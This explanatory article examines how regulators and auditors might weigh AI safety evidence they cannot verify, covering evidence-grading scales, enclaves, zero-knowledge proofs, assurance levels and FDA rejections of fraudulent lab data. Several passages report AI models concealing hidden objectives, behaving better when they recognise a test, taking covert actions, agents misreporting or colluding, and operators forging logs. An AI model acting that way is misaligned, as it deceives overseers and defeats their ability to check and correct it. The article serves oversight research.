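# How regulators and auditors should treat AI safety evidence they cannot verify

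## Why regulators need a rule for evidence they cannot check

Safety evidence is anything offered to show that an AI system, or the way a company runs it, is acceptably safe, such as test results, logs, internal documents and signed statements. Most of it comes from the developer, the company that built the system. An assessor, which may be a regulator, auditor, certifier or outside evaluator, tries to verify the evidence by checking for itself that it is authentic, complete and supports the developer's claim. Assessors often cannot finish this check, so they need a way to treat evidence that might be good but remains unverified. They can ignore it, give it less weight than verified evidence, or leave the decision to whoever is handling the file.

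### Who submits evidence, and what follows from it

Regulators decide whether to approve a system or keep it off the market, certifiers decide whether to grant a certificate, and auditors give an opinion. Once a system is running, somebody also has to decide whether people may keep using it. Older safety-critical industries have an established process for these decisions. The company writes a safety case, which is a structured argument that something, such as a nuclear plant, is safe, with the evidence attached. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) note in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that the regulator may then grant a certificate only if it is satisfied with the argument.

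Arrangements for the most capable AI models are looser. OpenAI ran its own evaluations of GPT-5 and brought in outside ones that "supplement" them, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. In November 2026 the company went further and signed agreements with four organisations that will work on its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Transluce will examine gaps in the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models while they train. OpenAI tied the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. The programme will produce a set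 of reports, which regulators, customers and the public can use as they see fit.

Auditors and evaluators can withhold judgment, but regulators have to make a decision. An auditor can issue a disclaimer of opinion, which states that the evidence was insufficient for any conclusion. Similarly, Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to the list of results in its *Scheming research*. The method in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) also allows for this, with three possible verdicts on a claim: supported, contradicted, or undecidable. But a regulator who finds a claim undecidable must still decide whether the system can be on the market, and that decision treats the uncheckable evidence as worth either something or nothing.

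### Why assessors cannot check everything

The simplest obstacle is that the developer refuses access. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reports that the US government has since dropped that request, so the episode shows how quickly access can change more than it shows a lasting refusal. In spring 2026, the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about an earlier Mythos model and still had no access to it, while OpenAI had volunteered access to one of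 its models, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*.

Sometimes outsiders cannot tell whether safety evidence exists at all. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its v3.2 model, the accompanying documentation did not mention any safety tests before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that the company might have run tests without disclosing them, or might have run none.

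Developers can also have good reasons for secrecy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that privacy law limits who may see some datasets, trade-secret protection covers others, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* mentions that companies also worry evaluators will carry what they learn to a rival. The usual compromise is to let one assessor see the material under a confidentiality agreement. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect a reader's ability to judge its findings, but it cannot publish what employees told it unless OpenAI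 formally attests to the statement or Apollo establishes the point independently. A regulator who reads Apollo's report may therefore be unable to check evidence that Apollo has verified.

Access to the records does not help much if the records are wrong. Logs from AI agents (systems that take actions with little supervision) usually come from the system under audit, and Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, observe that the agent, its provider or its host could alter them. Digital signatures only partly fix this, because a signature is good evidence that nobody changed a record after signing but no evidence that the record was true when the software wrote it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes a case in which an operator quietly swaps the audited model for a different one, and the operator's software can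 go on producing correctly signed records under the old model's name.

Some tests cannot be run again. AI companies often update their systems, and Brundage and colleagues found in their 2026 survey of current practice that outside evaluators frequently get no access to reassess them afterwards. The tested version or the log may also no longer exist. In a hypothetical case that Zhao wrote for teaching, an agent sent an email that required a person's prior approval, and the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. The auditor cannot establish whether anyone approved the email, however carefully they investigate.

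No amount of access removes the last obstacle, which is that some claims concern properties that present methods cannot detect. The standard example is the claim that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that conceals such an objective during testing produces the same test record as a model that never had one, so passing the test cannot distinguish between them. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes this a practical problem. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that evaluation awareness increasingly affects tests for deception.

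OpenAI and Apollo trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a written policy against scheming before it acted. They then measured covert actions, meaning cases where the model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4%, but OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warns that models' growing skill at recognising tests may confound such results. Some of the drop could come from a general improvement in behaviour, and some from the model behaving better only when it recognises a test. Even with the complete test records, a regulator would not know how much of the drop came from each.

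### Withheld evidence and out-of-reach evidence

These obstacles leave assessors with two kinds of evidence they cannot verify. Evidence is withheld if an assessor could verify it with full access but the developer does not grant that access. It is out of reach if no assessor could verify it with present methods, even with full access.

Evidence is still withheld when the developer has a good reason for secrecy, such as a privacy law that protects a training dataset, though a regulator may want to treat that developer more gently than one who simply refuses. Some records are harder to classify. A lost server log is out of reach now, but the developer could have kept a copy, and a regulator might reasonably hold the developer responsible for not doing so.

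The distinction between withheld evidence and evidence no one can obtain matters because a rule can change only what developers disclose. If a regulator penalises a developer for withholding evidence, the developer can avoid the penalty by providing access. Penalising developers for evidence no one can obtain affects honest and dishonest developers alike, since none of them can provide it.

Seth and Sankarapu draw a similar distinction in their comparison of AI laws and guidelines. For each one, they compare the level of access its safety claims presuppose with the level outside verifiers have. They judge that negotiating deeper access could close some of the gaps, including the one for the EU AI Act's duties on the riskiest general-purpose models. They judge that no verification tool now in wide use could close others, including the one for California's SB 53. This second group is broader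 than "out of reach" as defined above, since a tool may exist without being in wide use. They cite experiments in which classifiers reading a model's internal activations caught 95–99% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-alarm rate. Those experiments needed access to the model's internals, which outside verifiers do not have under current laws, so part of the evidence about deception is withheld. The full claim, that the model has no hidden objective of any kind, remains out of reach because a detector that works on staged examples of concealment might miss a kind that nobody staged.

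Most real disputes mix the two in this way, and the developer is often the first to decide which is which. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the Apollo agreement lets OpenAI withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Saying that disclosure is technically infeasible is close to saying that the evidence cannot be obtained, and an outsider can do little to test that claim.

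The agreement was under strain within three weeks. In early December 2026, Alex Meinke of Apollo said publicly that OpenAI was interpreting the assessment as covering only part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) adds that neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused. Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, expects that Apollo will probably have to report that it reached no conclusion. If that happens, readers will want to know why, but nobody outside the two organisations can currently say how far it would be due to restricted access and how far to the limits of the science.

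### Three default rules

In 2020, Brundage, Avin and colleagues warned that an environment of mostly unverifiable claims about AI could encourage "blind trust or blind rejection", leading to both over-use and under-use of the technology. They defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true can be assessed using evidence and arguments. They supported their warning with argument, not empirical findings. They mainly proposed making more claims checkable, through outside audits, better record-keeping and secure hardware, so that confidence could be proportional to evidence. In a footnote, they conceded that not all important claims can be verified. The paper sets the same goal for those claims but gives no procedure for deciding how much confidence the evidence justifies.

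A default rule is one such procedure. It fixes how assessors treat unverifiable evidence unless someone shows that a stated exception applies. Under *rejection*, the evidence has no part in the decision. Under *discounting*, it counts, but for less than verified evidence would. Under *local discretion*, each assessor decides case by case how much to rely on it, if at all. Verification is usually a matter of degree, so any of these rules also needs a way to grade it. A fourth possibility is a permissive default, which corresponds to blind trust. Unverified evidence then counts at or near full weight until someone shows reason to doubt it. Few regulators would write that down as policy, but they can still end up with it. At the lowest of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2026, auditors take company statements largely at face value, while the highest level, designed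 to catch deliberate deception, is not feasible today.

If regulators write no rule for evidence they cannot check, they leave each inspector to decide what it proves. Suppose a law requires a developer to keep logs but doesn't specify what the logs prove. Two inspectors receive the same log, written entirely by the developer's software. One accepts it as proof that a person approved every outgoing message. The other looks for an independent record, finds none, and treats the claim as unsupported. Neither has broken a rule, so the outcome for the developer depends on which inspector reviews the log.

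Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which will apply to a first group of high-risk systems from December 2027, requires that these systems be able to record events automatically. Zhao notes that it doesn't specify which records settle a given claim, and neither do the draft guidance documents on logging and evaluation that Zhao examined in September 2026. Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to interpret a system's output correctly, but Seth and Sankarapu find that it includes no verification method and no threshold for how faithful an explanation must be. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the UK's 2026 toolkit for public-sector AI also calls for logging without indicating how much a log proves. Legislators may have wanted to leave these questions to assessors' judgement, or may not have thought about them, but inspectors have the same freedom either way.

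### What one unverified report is worth

In a hypothetical example, a regulator receives 1,000 AI systems, of which 700 are safe and 300 are unsafe. An available test would pass 95% of the safe systems and 20% of the unsafe ones. The regulator approves a system if it is at least 80% likely to be safe. The regulator receives developers' reports that their systems passed, but cannot see the test records.

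If every developer ran the test honestly, the results would look like this:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Unsafe | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 725 | 275 | 1,000 |

Before any test, a system picked at random has a 70% chance of being safe. After a genuine pass, it is one of the 725 in the first column, of which 665 are safe:

P(safe | pass) = 665 / 725 ≈ 0.917, or about 92%.

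The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the system is safe than if it is unsafe. For a pass, this is 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75. The starting odds of safe to unsafe are 700 to 300, or about 2.33 to 1. Multiplying by 4.75 gives about 11.1 to 1, which is a probability of about 92%. Ignoring the report amounts to giving it a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 70%.

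The regulator's threshold lies between those two figures, so the decision depends on how much weight the regulator gives the report. A regulator who ignores all such reports and has no other evidence keeps all 1,000 systems off the market, including the 665 safe ones that passed. If every report is true, a regulator who gives them full weight approves 725 systems, 60 of them unsafe. But the 92% applies only to systems that really passed, and the regulator has only the developer's word for that. If some developers whose systems failed also report passes, the probability that a system reported to have passed is safe drops below 92%, by an amount that depends on how many do so.

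## Grading how far evidence can be checked

How far that probability drops depends partly on how easily a developer could fake a pass. A developer can easily make up a sentence in an email, but a record from tamper-resistant hardware is much harder to fake. Before applying any default rule, a regulator therefore needs to sort evidence by how far someone could check it. This includes checking whether the record is authentic, but even an authentic record can be incomplete or fail to support the developer's claim.

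### Who could have falsified the record

In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed a scale from 0 to 3 for grading evidence from AI agents. A record's grade depends on who could have falsified it without an auditor noticing. In Zhao's example, an auditor wants to know whether a person approved an email before an agent sent it.

Grade 0 is the agent's own account, such as a summary stating that a manager approved an email. The agent could have made this up, and anyone who controls the agent or its servers could have changed it. Grade 1 is a log that the developer or a hosting company keeps. The agent can't edit this log, but the developer, the host and the people who run the agent still can.

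At grade 2, software signs each log entry, and the operator regularly sends an outside witness a fingerprint of the log, which is a short code computed from its contents. Any change to the log produces a different code, so nobody can rewrite or delete an entry undetected once the witness has the fingerprint. However, the developer can still write and sign a false entry before sending the fingerprint. At grade 3, the records come from hardware that proves which software produced them. To falsify these records, someone would have to compromise the hardware, which its manufacturer or a very skilled attacker might manage.

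Each grade exposes every kind of tampering that the grade below does, plus at least one more. When a conclusion depends on several records, Ghanem and Al-Bander give it the grade of the lowest-graded record. Extra access doesn't raise the grade. An auditor who can read every internal file is still at grade 1 if the developer could have edited those files beforehand.

The grade a regulator needs therefore depends on whom it distrusts. Server logs may be enough to catch an agent that misreports its own actions, but they offer little protection against a developer that wants approval for its product. Even grade 2 evidence can be false if that developer lies when recording it.

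### Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

Grade 3 relies mainly on attestation. Some processors can set up an enclave, in effect a small encrypted computer inside the larger one. Even the machine's owner cannot see inside the enclave. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs it with a secret key that never leaves the chip. An outsider who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature and learn which software is running.

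*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to let a developer and an auditor who distrust each other run a test together. Each checks the enclave's signature, then the developer sends in its encrypted model and the auditor sends in its encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and signs the result together with fingerprints of the model and the test, so neither side has to show the other its material. If the developer later serves the model from an enclave too, users can check that the fingerprint still matches and detect whether the operator has swapped the model.

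The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Because of memory limits, the researchers had to compress the model, which scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on a graphics processor. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on comparable processors without an enclave, and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The paper's introduction says the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as a graphics processor, but by these prices it costs about 48 times as much, and 21.7 is the ratio for the comparable processors without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times.

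According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried enclaves on NVIDIA's H100 chips, though as of January 2026 only with small systems that were not in production. Even with better chips, users will still have to trust the manufacturer. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that attestation proves which code ran, but not that the code behaved correctly.

A zero-knowledge proof gives a similar guarantee without a trusted manufacturer. The developer publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties the developer to one set of model weights without revealing them. It then runs the model and expresses the whole computation as equations. The checker poses random challenges, and a developer who altered any step would almost certainly fail them. The checker learns only that the committed model produced this output from this input.

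Checking such a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports close to 15 minutes to prove a single pass of text through a 13-billion-parameter model. A single step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes to prove, about a thousand times longer than the step itself. For a 7-billion-parameter model, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. The same paper proposes a method that needs less computation, in which the developer commits to a record of the computation and then reveals only part of it for checking. Xia and colleagues also list a vendor's claim of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model, which would be far faster than the academic systems, but the claim comes from a blog post without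 peer review.

A proof can also cover a model's score on a test. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes one for a committed model on inputs that an auditor chooses, and Xia and colleagues report a time of 131 seconds for it at 13 billion parameters. This figure is the sum of benchmarks of separate operations on synthetic data, not the running time of a complete audit. The guarantee is also narrow. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a dishonest developer can earn a valid certificate for a model that performs badly on fresh data.

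### What the record covers

An authentic record can mislead a reader who assumes it covers more than it does. Joel Hillier of Certisyn, a verification infrastructure company, applied an earlier version of Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale to the company's records of 3,413 public web addresses. He had to exclude 82 addresses because the company's tool might have read only part of the content. In 74 of those cases, the tool had stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A fingerprint of the truncated content is correct, but it is evidence only about the part that the tool read, even if Certisyn signs it, sends it to a witness or computes it in an enclave.

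In a revision of their paper, Ghanem and Al-Bander adopted Hillier's remedy, which is to include a statement of scope in every record that a conclusion depends on. The statement should cover whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the record-keeper excluded and why. Without it, a record of any grade supports conclusions only about what was observed.

For example, a developer might submit attested results from 500 test runs without saying how many it ran in total. A regulator can accept that those runs took place and produced those results, but it can't infer the system's failure rate, because the developer may have left out the failures. A declaration of scope could also be false, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want third parties to recompute the exclusions from the stated population. They keep scope separate from the evidence grade because showing that a record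 is authentic doesn't show that it is complete, or vice versa.

### Grading the whole audit

Good records don't help much if the auditor is unreliable, so Ghanem and Al-Bander also score an audit from 0 to 3 on two further axes. The first is who controls the auditor. A developer that reviews its own work scores 0, an outside firm that the developer pays scores 2, and an auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access, scores 3. The second axis matters when the auditor uses AI. It considers how many components the auditing system shares with the audited one, because two systems built on the same model tend to miss the same faults.

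The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three scores, because a single weak point, such as forged records or a dishonest auditor, can produce an undeserved good report even when the rest of the audit is sound. If a regulator appoints the auditor, but the auditor runs the developer's own model on the agent's own account of events, the audit gets a 0.

When a developer won't disclose a system's lineage (the models, guardrails and hosting it uses), Ghanem and Al-Bander cap the shared-components score at 1, however different the two systems may really be. The lowest score sets the grade for the whole audit, so the audit can't rise above grade 1, and their provisional minimum for high-risk systems is 2. This gives developers a reason to disclose, because doing so can lift the cap. The disclosure has to describe what was actually running, because one guardrail package shipped with most of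 its rules silently switched off.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also modelled how many faults different audits would find. In one case, an internal team uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. They assume that each agent misses 10% of faults, that 90% of those misses have shared causes, and that the team reports 60% of the faults it catches. Out of 1,000 faults, the audited agent misses 100. The second agent misses about 90 of the same faults and catches about 9.9, so the team reports about 5.9% of the faults the audited agent missed.

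Nobody has measured any of these inputs for real audits, so the 5.9% depends on assumed values and shouldn't be quoted as a detection rate. When Ghanem and Al-Bander varied the shared-cause and reporting assumptions over ranges they considered plausible, the result moved between 2.0% and 15.7%. The 5.9% also applies to only two of their four types of fault. They assume that the other two, an operator rewriting the log and secret coordination between the agents, leave no usable trace in ordinary logs, so their model gives zero for both.

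The paper also acknowledges weaknesses in the lowest-score rule. A 2 on one axis needn't offer the same protection as a 2 on another, and splitting one axis into finer steps would change audits' grades even if the audits stayed the same. Audits with the same grade can also differ greatly. In the model, grade-1 audits have between a 0% and a 51.6% chance of surfacing the fault that an adversary would choose. The best of these, by an internal team with attested records and a different model, fails the minimum for high-risk systems but outperforms an audit that just meets it, which has a 45.8% chance.

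Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the rule of using the lowest score partly because averaging is worse. Averaging overstates an audit's protection relative to the model in 92% of the 64 possible score combinations, compared with 27% for the lowest score. Multiplying the scores overstates protection even less often but understates it more. Because any single number loses information, they require auditors to publish all three scores.

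The paper's results also depend on which kinds of cheating the model includes. None of the four original faults needs grade-3 evidence. Adding a provider that fabricates records before committing to them reduced the worst-case result to zero for every audit with evidence below grade 3, including one that just meets the paper's own high-risk minimum.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues published four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how thoroughly auditors have examined a company and what the auditors still have to take on trust.

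| Level | What auditors take on trust | What they can detect | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Most of what the company tells them | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | That the areas they sampled are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Negligence; favourable results picked from a larger set; gaps between policy and practice | $1 million or more |
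| AAL-3, high | That monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | That nobody has an unknown way to evade checks or break well-studied cryptography | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as loose and very uncertain. An AAL-1 audit typically takes a few weeks and relies on outside access to the model and some internal information. At AAL-2, auditors spend months gathering direct evidence: they repeat a sample of the company's own tests, interview staff and check that the model they examined is the one in use. AAL-3 adds full access to the models and continuous monitoring over several years, and AAL-4 adds attested hardware and unannounced inspections.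 At the higher levels, Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors check for withheld information and let them draw adverse inferences from unjustified refusals.

In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. They thought the two higher levels might be ready during 2027 if major investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. But AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits are better at finding mistakes than fraud, so a regulator that suspects deliberate deception would need a kind of audit that was not yet practical when they wrote.

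The levels and the evidence grades measure different things. An AAL-1 auditor who accepts a written statement from the company relies on grade-0 evidence. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues expect logs with cryptographic proof of origin, because the company could have forged files even if the auditor has full access to them.

### The audit gap

Even genuine and complete records may not support the claim. For example, Seth and Sankarapu argue that testing can't rule out a hidden objective. Suppose a model with no hidden objective passes a test 95% of the time, and so does a model that conceals one perfectly. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, so the regulator learns nothing from a pass about whether there is a hidden objective. Attested hardware can prove that the pass was real, but it doesn't change the ratio.

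A model that sometimes gave itself away would push the ratio above 1. To work out how far above, a regulator would need to know how often such models give themselves away, and it can't learn that from the ones that were never caught.

This problem doesn't affect every safety claim. Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient for showing that a model has a capability, or for measuring bias and robustness within set bounds, but not for showing that a model has no hidden objective or doesn't deceive. A model that writes working attack code in a test has shown that it can, but a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere.

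They propose adding evidence from inside the model. A developer would supply, for instance, a classifier that reads the model's internal activations. An outside verifier would then try to reproduce the results in an enclave and publish the outcome, even if the attempt failed. They think parts of this are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set of checks is not feasible for models above about 405 billion. They acknowledge that a developer could train a model to give reassuring internal readings, which would recreate the original problem in a more technical form.

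In their comparison of AI laws and guidelines, Seth and Sankarapu use "audit gap" to mean the difference between the access verifiers need and the access they have. They rank access in five levels, from lowest to highest: querying the model, reading documents, seeing some of the model's internals, seeing all of them, and having the powers of a state authority. They rate 21 instruments green if there is no gap, amber if negotiation could close it, and red if no widely used tool could.

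The colours don't follow consistently from this rule. Outside verifiers can at least query models, so an instrument whose evidence requires no more access than that should be green. Of the nine such instruments, eight are amber and one, Singapore's AI Verify, is part green and part amber. The EU AI Act's Article 55 and California's SB 53 have identical access codes, but one is amber and the other red. The United Arab Emirates' AI strategy is amber even though it has no access code.

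The colours seem to reflect the authors' view of what each instrument requires developers to prove. For example, they summarise SB 53 as requiring a report on catastrophic-risk assessment and prompt reporting of critical incidents. They infer that the report must rule out hidden objectives, and they code the law red because nobody can verify that. Someone who read the law as requiring only an honest account of the developer's assessment could reasonably choose another colour.

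The paper also has smaller problems. The text counts four red rows, but the full table has three, and one of those is a Californian bill that never became law. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary legal text, and SB 53 is the only red one among them. They tested their conclusions by recoding five disputed amber rows and still found no instrument whose claims were all verifiable. But in that test they still assumed that the instruments call for proof that hidden properties are absent, which is the most debatable part of the coding. They acknowledge that the coding is partly normative and invite others to replicate it.

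The argument about identical test records doesn't depend on the colour coding. A regulator can apply it to any claim by asking whether a system that violated the claim could have produced the same evidence. The colours are a weaker guide, and a regulator shouldn't treat them as a list of laws that are impossible to comply with.

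## Rejection: excluding evidence that cannot be verified

A regulator that has graded its evidence can set a minimum grade and exclude everything below it from the decision. Each item must meet that minimum before anyone weighs it. An item that falls short has no effect on the decision, however persuasive it looks. The decision-maker may still find the admitted evidence unconvincing.

### How the gate works

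A regulator could admit only evidence that meets a minimum grade on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. For example, it might admit test results only if an outside witness holds a fingerprint of the log and the developer has declared its total number of runs.

Who applies the test also matters, because an official who has read a favorable report may find it hard to disregard, even if the rules require it. American courts reduce this problem by having a judge decide what the jury may hear. A regulator could have a records team screen the file before the assessors see it, though a small agency may not have enough staff.

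A developer whose evidence is rejected should usually be able to repair it and try again. If logs were missing, the developer can hand them over. If nobody trusts the original test, an outside laboratory can run a new one, provided the tested version of the model still exists. Repair works when the developer has withheld evidence, but no resubmission would pass if the evidence cannot be obtained.

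Excluding a report doesn't show that it is false. The regulator has to decide separately whether to also assume something worse about the developer.

### What a gate achieves

In the earlier example with 1,000 systems, a developer could win approval with a made-up passing result if the regulator took reports at face value. With a gate that excludes unverifiable evidence, the made-up result would not affect the decision. The developer would have to forge evidence that passes the verification test, so the gate's effectiveness depends on how well the test detects forgeries.

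A gate also makes assessors more consistent. The two inspectors who disagreed about the email log would have reached the same answer under a rule that requires an independent record of approval. A rule that requires "reliable" evidence would not have helped, because they disagreed about whether the log was reliable.

Rejection also gives developers a reason to open their records. If only checkable results count, a developer whose system really passed has more to gain from giving access than from withholding it. As with repair, this works only when the evidence can't be verified because the developer is withholding it.

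### Stein's argument for excluding untestable evidence

In the early nineteenth century, Jeremy Bentham questioned why courts should exclude any relevant evidence, and legal scholars have argued about it since. American courts exclude several kinds, including much hearsay, in which a witness repeats what somebody else said outside court. Stein (2013), in *Inefficient Evidence*, defends these exclusions using a measure from engineering, the signal-to-noise ratio.

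He starts with the range of probabilities that a piece of evidence could support. The average is the signal, and the distance from the average to either extreme is the noise. Evidence that could support a probability of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 has a signal of 0.5 and noise of 0.1, so its signal-to-noise ratio is 5. Evidence that could equally support 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 has the same signal, but its noise is 0.4, so its ratio is 1.25.

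Poor evidence can score well on this measure. Stein imagines a man with three perjury convictions who gives his brother an alibi. The court might put the chance that he is telling the truth at 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, which gives a ratio of 2. Stein would admit this testimony because the court knows roughly how little to trust it. He would exclude testimony from a witness who heard from a friend that the defendant committed murder. The court can't question the friend about what he saw or why he said it, so the chance that his statement is true could be anywhere from near 0 to near 1.

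A safety report resembles the friend's statement if the developer has no track record and no files open to inspection. If the developer exaggerated its last five results, its report is more like the brother's alibi. On Stein's reasoning, a regulator could admit that report and give it very little weight.

Bentham and his successors would let whoever decides the facts consider all relevant evidence case by case, as courts in most countries do. They object to rules that exclude evidence because even weak evidence can sometimes correct a mistake, but only if the court hears it. Stein replies that courts spend time on noisy evidence without becoming much more accurate, and that because American courts handle millions of cases a year, the wasted time adds up.

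How well this answer applies to AI depends on the number of cases. A regulator with thousands of recruitment tools to assess resembles a busy court system. One that oversees a dozen frontier models can probably examine each doubtful item closely, so it needs another reason for an exclusion rule, such as deterring fabrication.

Stein's ratio also has the technical problem of depending on how the question is worded. The alibi scores 2 if the court asks whether the brother is telling the truth. If it asks whether he is lying, the probabilities become 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the same testimony scores 8. A regulator who used the ratio as an admission test could get different results by asking whether a system is unsafe instead of whether it is safe. The likelihood ratio avoids this problem, because rewording the question only inverts it. But to calculate it, the regulator has to know how often an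 unsafe system would come with the same report, which is usually unknown when the report cannot be verified.

*Minimal Rationality and The Law of Evidence* (Allen, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) disputes the broader view that evidence law improves accuracy by requiring reliable evidence. If the paper is right, American courts are a weaker precedent for excluding unverifiable evidence than Stein suggests, although his argument about cost could still hold.

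Stein makes an exception for criminal defendants, whom he would let present noisy evidence of their innocence if they couldn't obtain anything better. Criminal courts are lenient towards defendants because they would rather free a guilty person than convict an innocent one. A safety regulator, however, would often rather delay a safe system than release a dangerous one. For that regulator, the equivalent exception would admit unverified evidence of danger, but not unverified evidence of safety from a developer who can't obtain anything better.

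### The FDA and the testing laboratories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has rejected safety evidence from particular suppliers. Medical device companies often hire outside laboratories to test, for instance, whether a device's materials damage cells or irritate skin. In *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions* (2024), a letter to device companies, the FDA warned that a growing number of these laboratories were fabricating results or copying them from other companies' files. It told companies to verify all outside testing themselves, but acknowledged that they might struggle to recognise data copied from another company's submission. Lenz and Mullen (2024), in *Bad Labs! Bad Labs?*, complained that the letter didn't describe the fraud, so it gave companies little help in spotting bad laboratories.

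In September 2024, after inspecting two Chinese laboratories, Mid-Link and SDWH, the FDA announced that it did not intend to authorise devices whose approval depended on their data. That December it sent Mid-Link a list of suspicious results: cell-toxicity studies from different dates had identical or nearly identical results, and separate groups of guinea pigs had exactly the same sets of starting weights. The agency asked Mid-Link to explain these anomalies and to say whether other studies had the same problem. It also asked how Mid-Link's procedures had allowed the anomalies, why its checks had missed them and why the agency should trust any of its data.

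Mid-Link replied with a plan for an investigation that an independent third party would verify, but it didn't fully answer any of the questions. In a February 2025 letter, the FDA said it would reject all data from all studies at the laboratory until Mid-Link showed that it had fixed the problems. The agency also reserved the right to inspect and declined to meet until the investigation was complete. In May 2025 the FDA announced the same treatment for both laboratories, as Bloomberg Law's *FDA's Device Center Rejects Data From Two Facilities in China* (2025) reported on 22 May.

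A third laboratory, CCIC Huatongwei in Suzhou, did more than the other two to address the FDA's concerns, sending new procedures, training records and explanations for individual anomalies. In a 51-page letter in June 2026, the FDA still rejected all the laboratory's data, partly because the laboratory had investigated only the studies that the agency had named. The FDA gave no credit for three attachments from SDWH because it was already rejecting SDWH's data. In July 2026, the FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* still listed all three laboratories as rejected, 17 months after the letter to Mid-Link.

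The FDA stopped accepting reports from these laboratories because it had strong signs of falsification, not simply because it couldn't verify the reports. Until it found the anomalies, such reports could count towards approval. An AI regulator that copied this approach would accept unverified reports until it found signs of falsification. It might also detect fewer falsified reports than the FDA did, because the FDA could compare many similar studies and notice that different guinea pigs had the same weights. A regulator with a single developer's report on a new kind of model has little to compare it with.

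Rejecting everything from a laboratory may also exclude genuine studies. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) points out that the FDA's decision affects every applicant that used Mid-Link, including companies that may not have known about the problem. The FDA acknowledges that such decisions can delay patients' access to devices and disrupt supplies. Companies do have recourse. According to Lachman Consultants' *Two Chinese Testing Labs Come Under Serious FDA Scrutiny* (2025), in similar cases the FDA has required them to repeat the studies at a different research organisation or justify the reliability of the results. The agency's announcements give no figures for fabrication before and after the refusals, so it is hard to judge whether the refusals deterred anyone.

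### The EPA's rule on unavailable data

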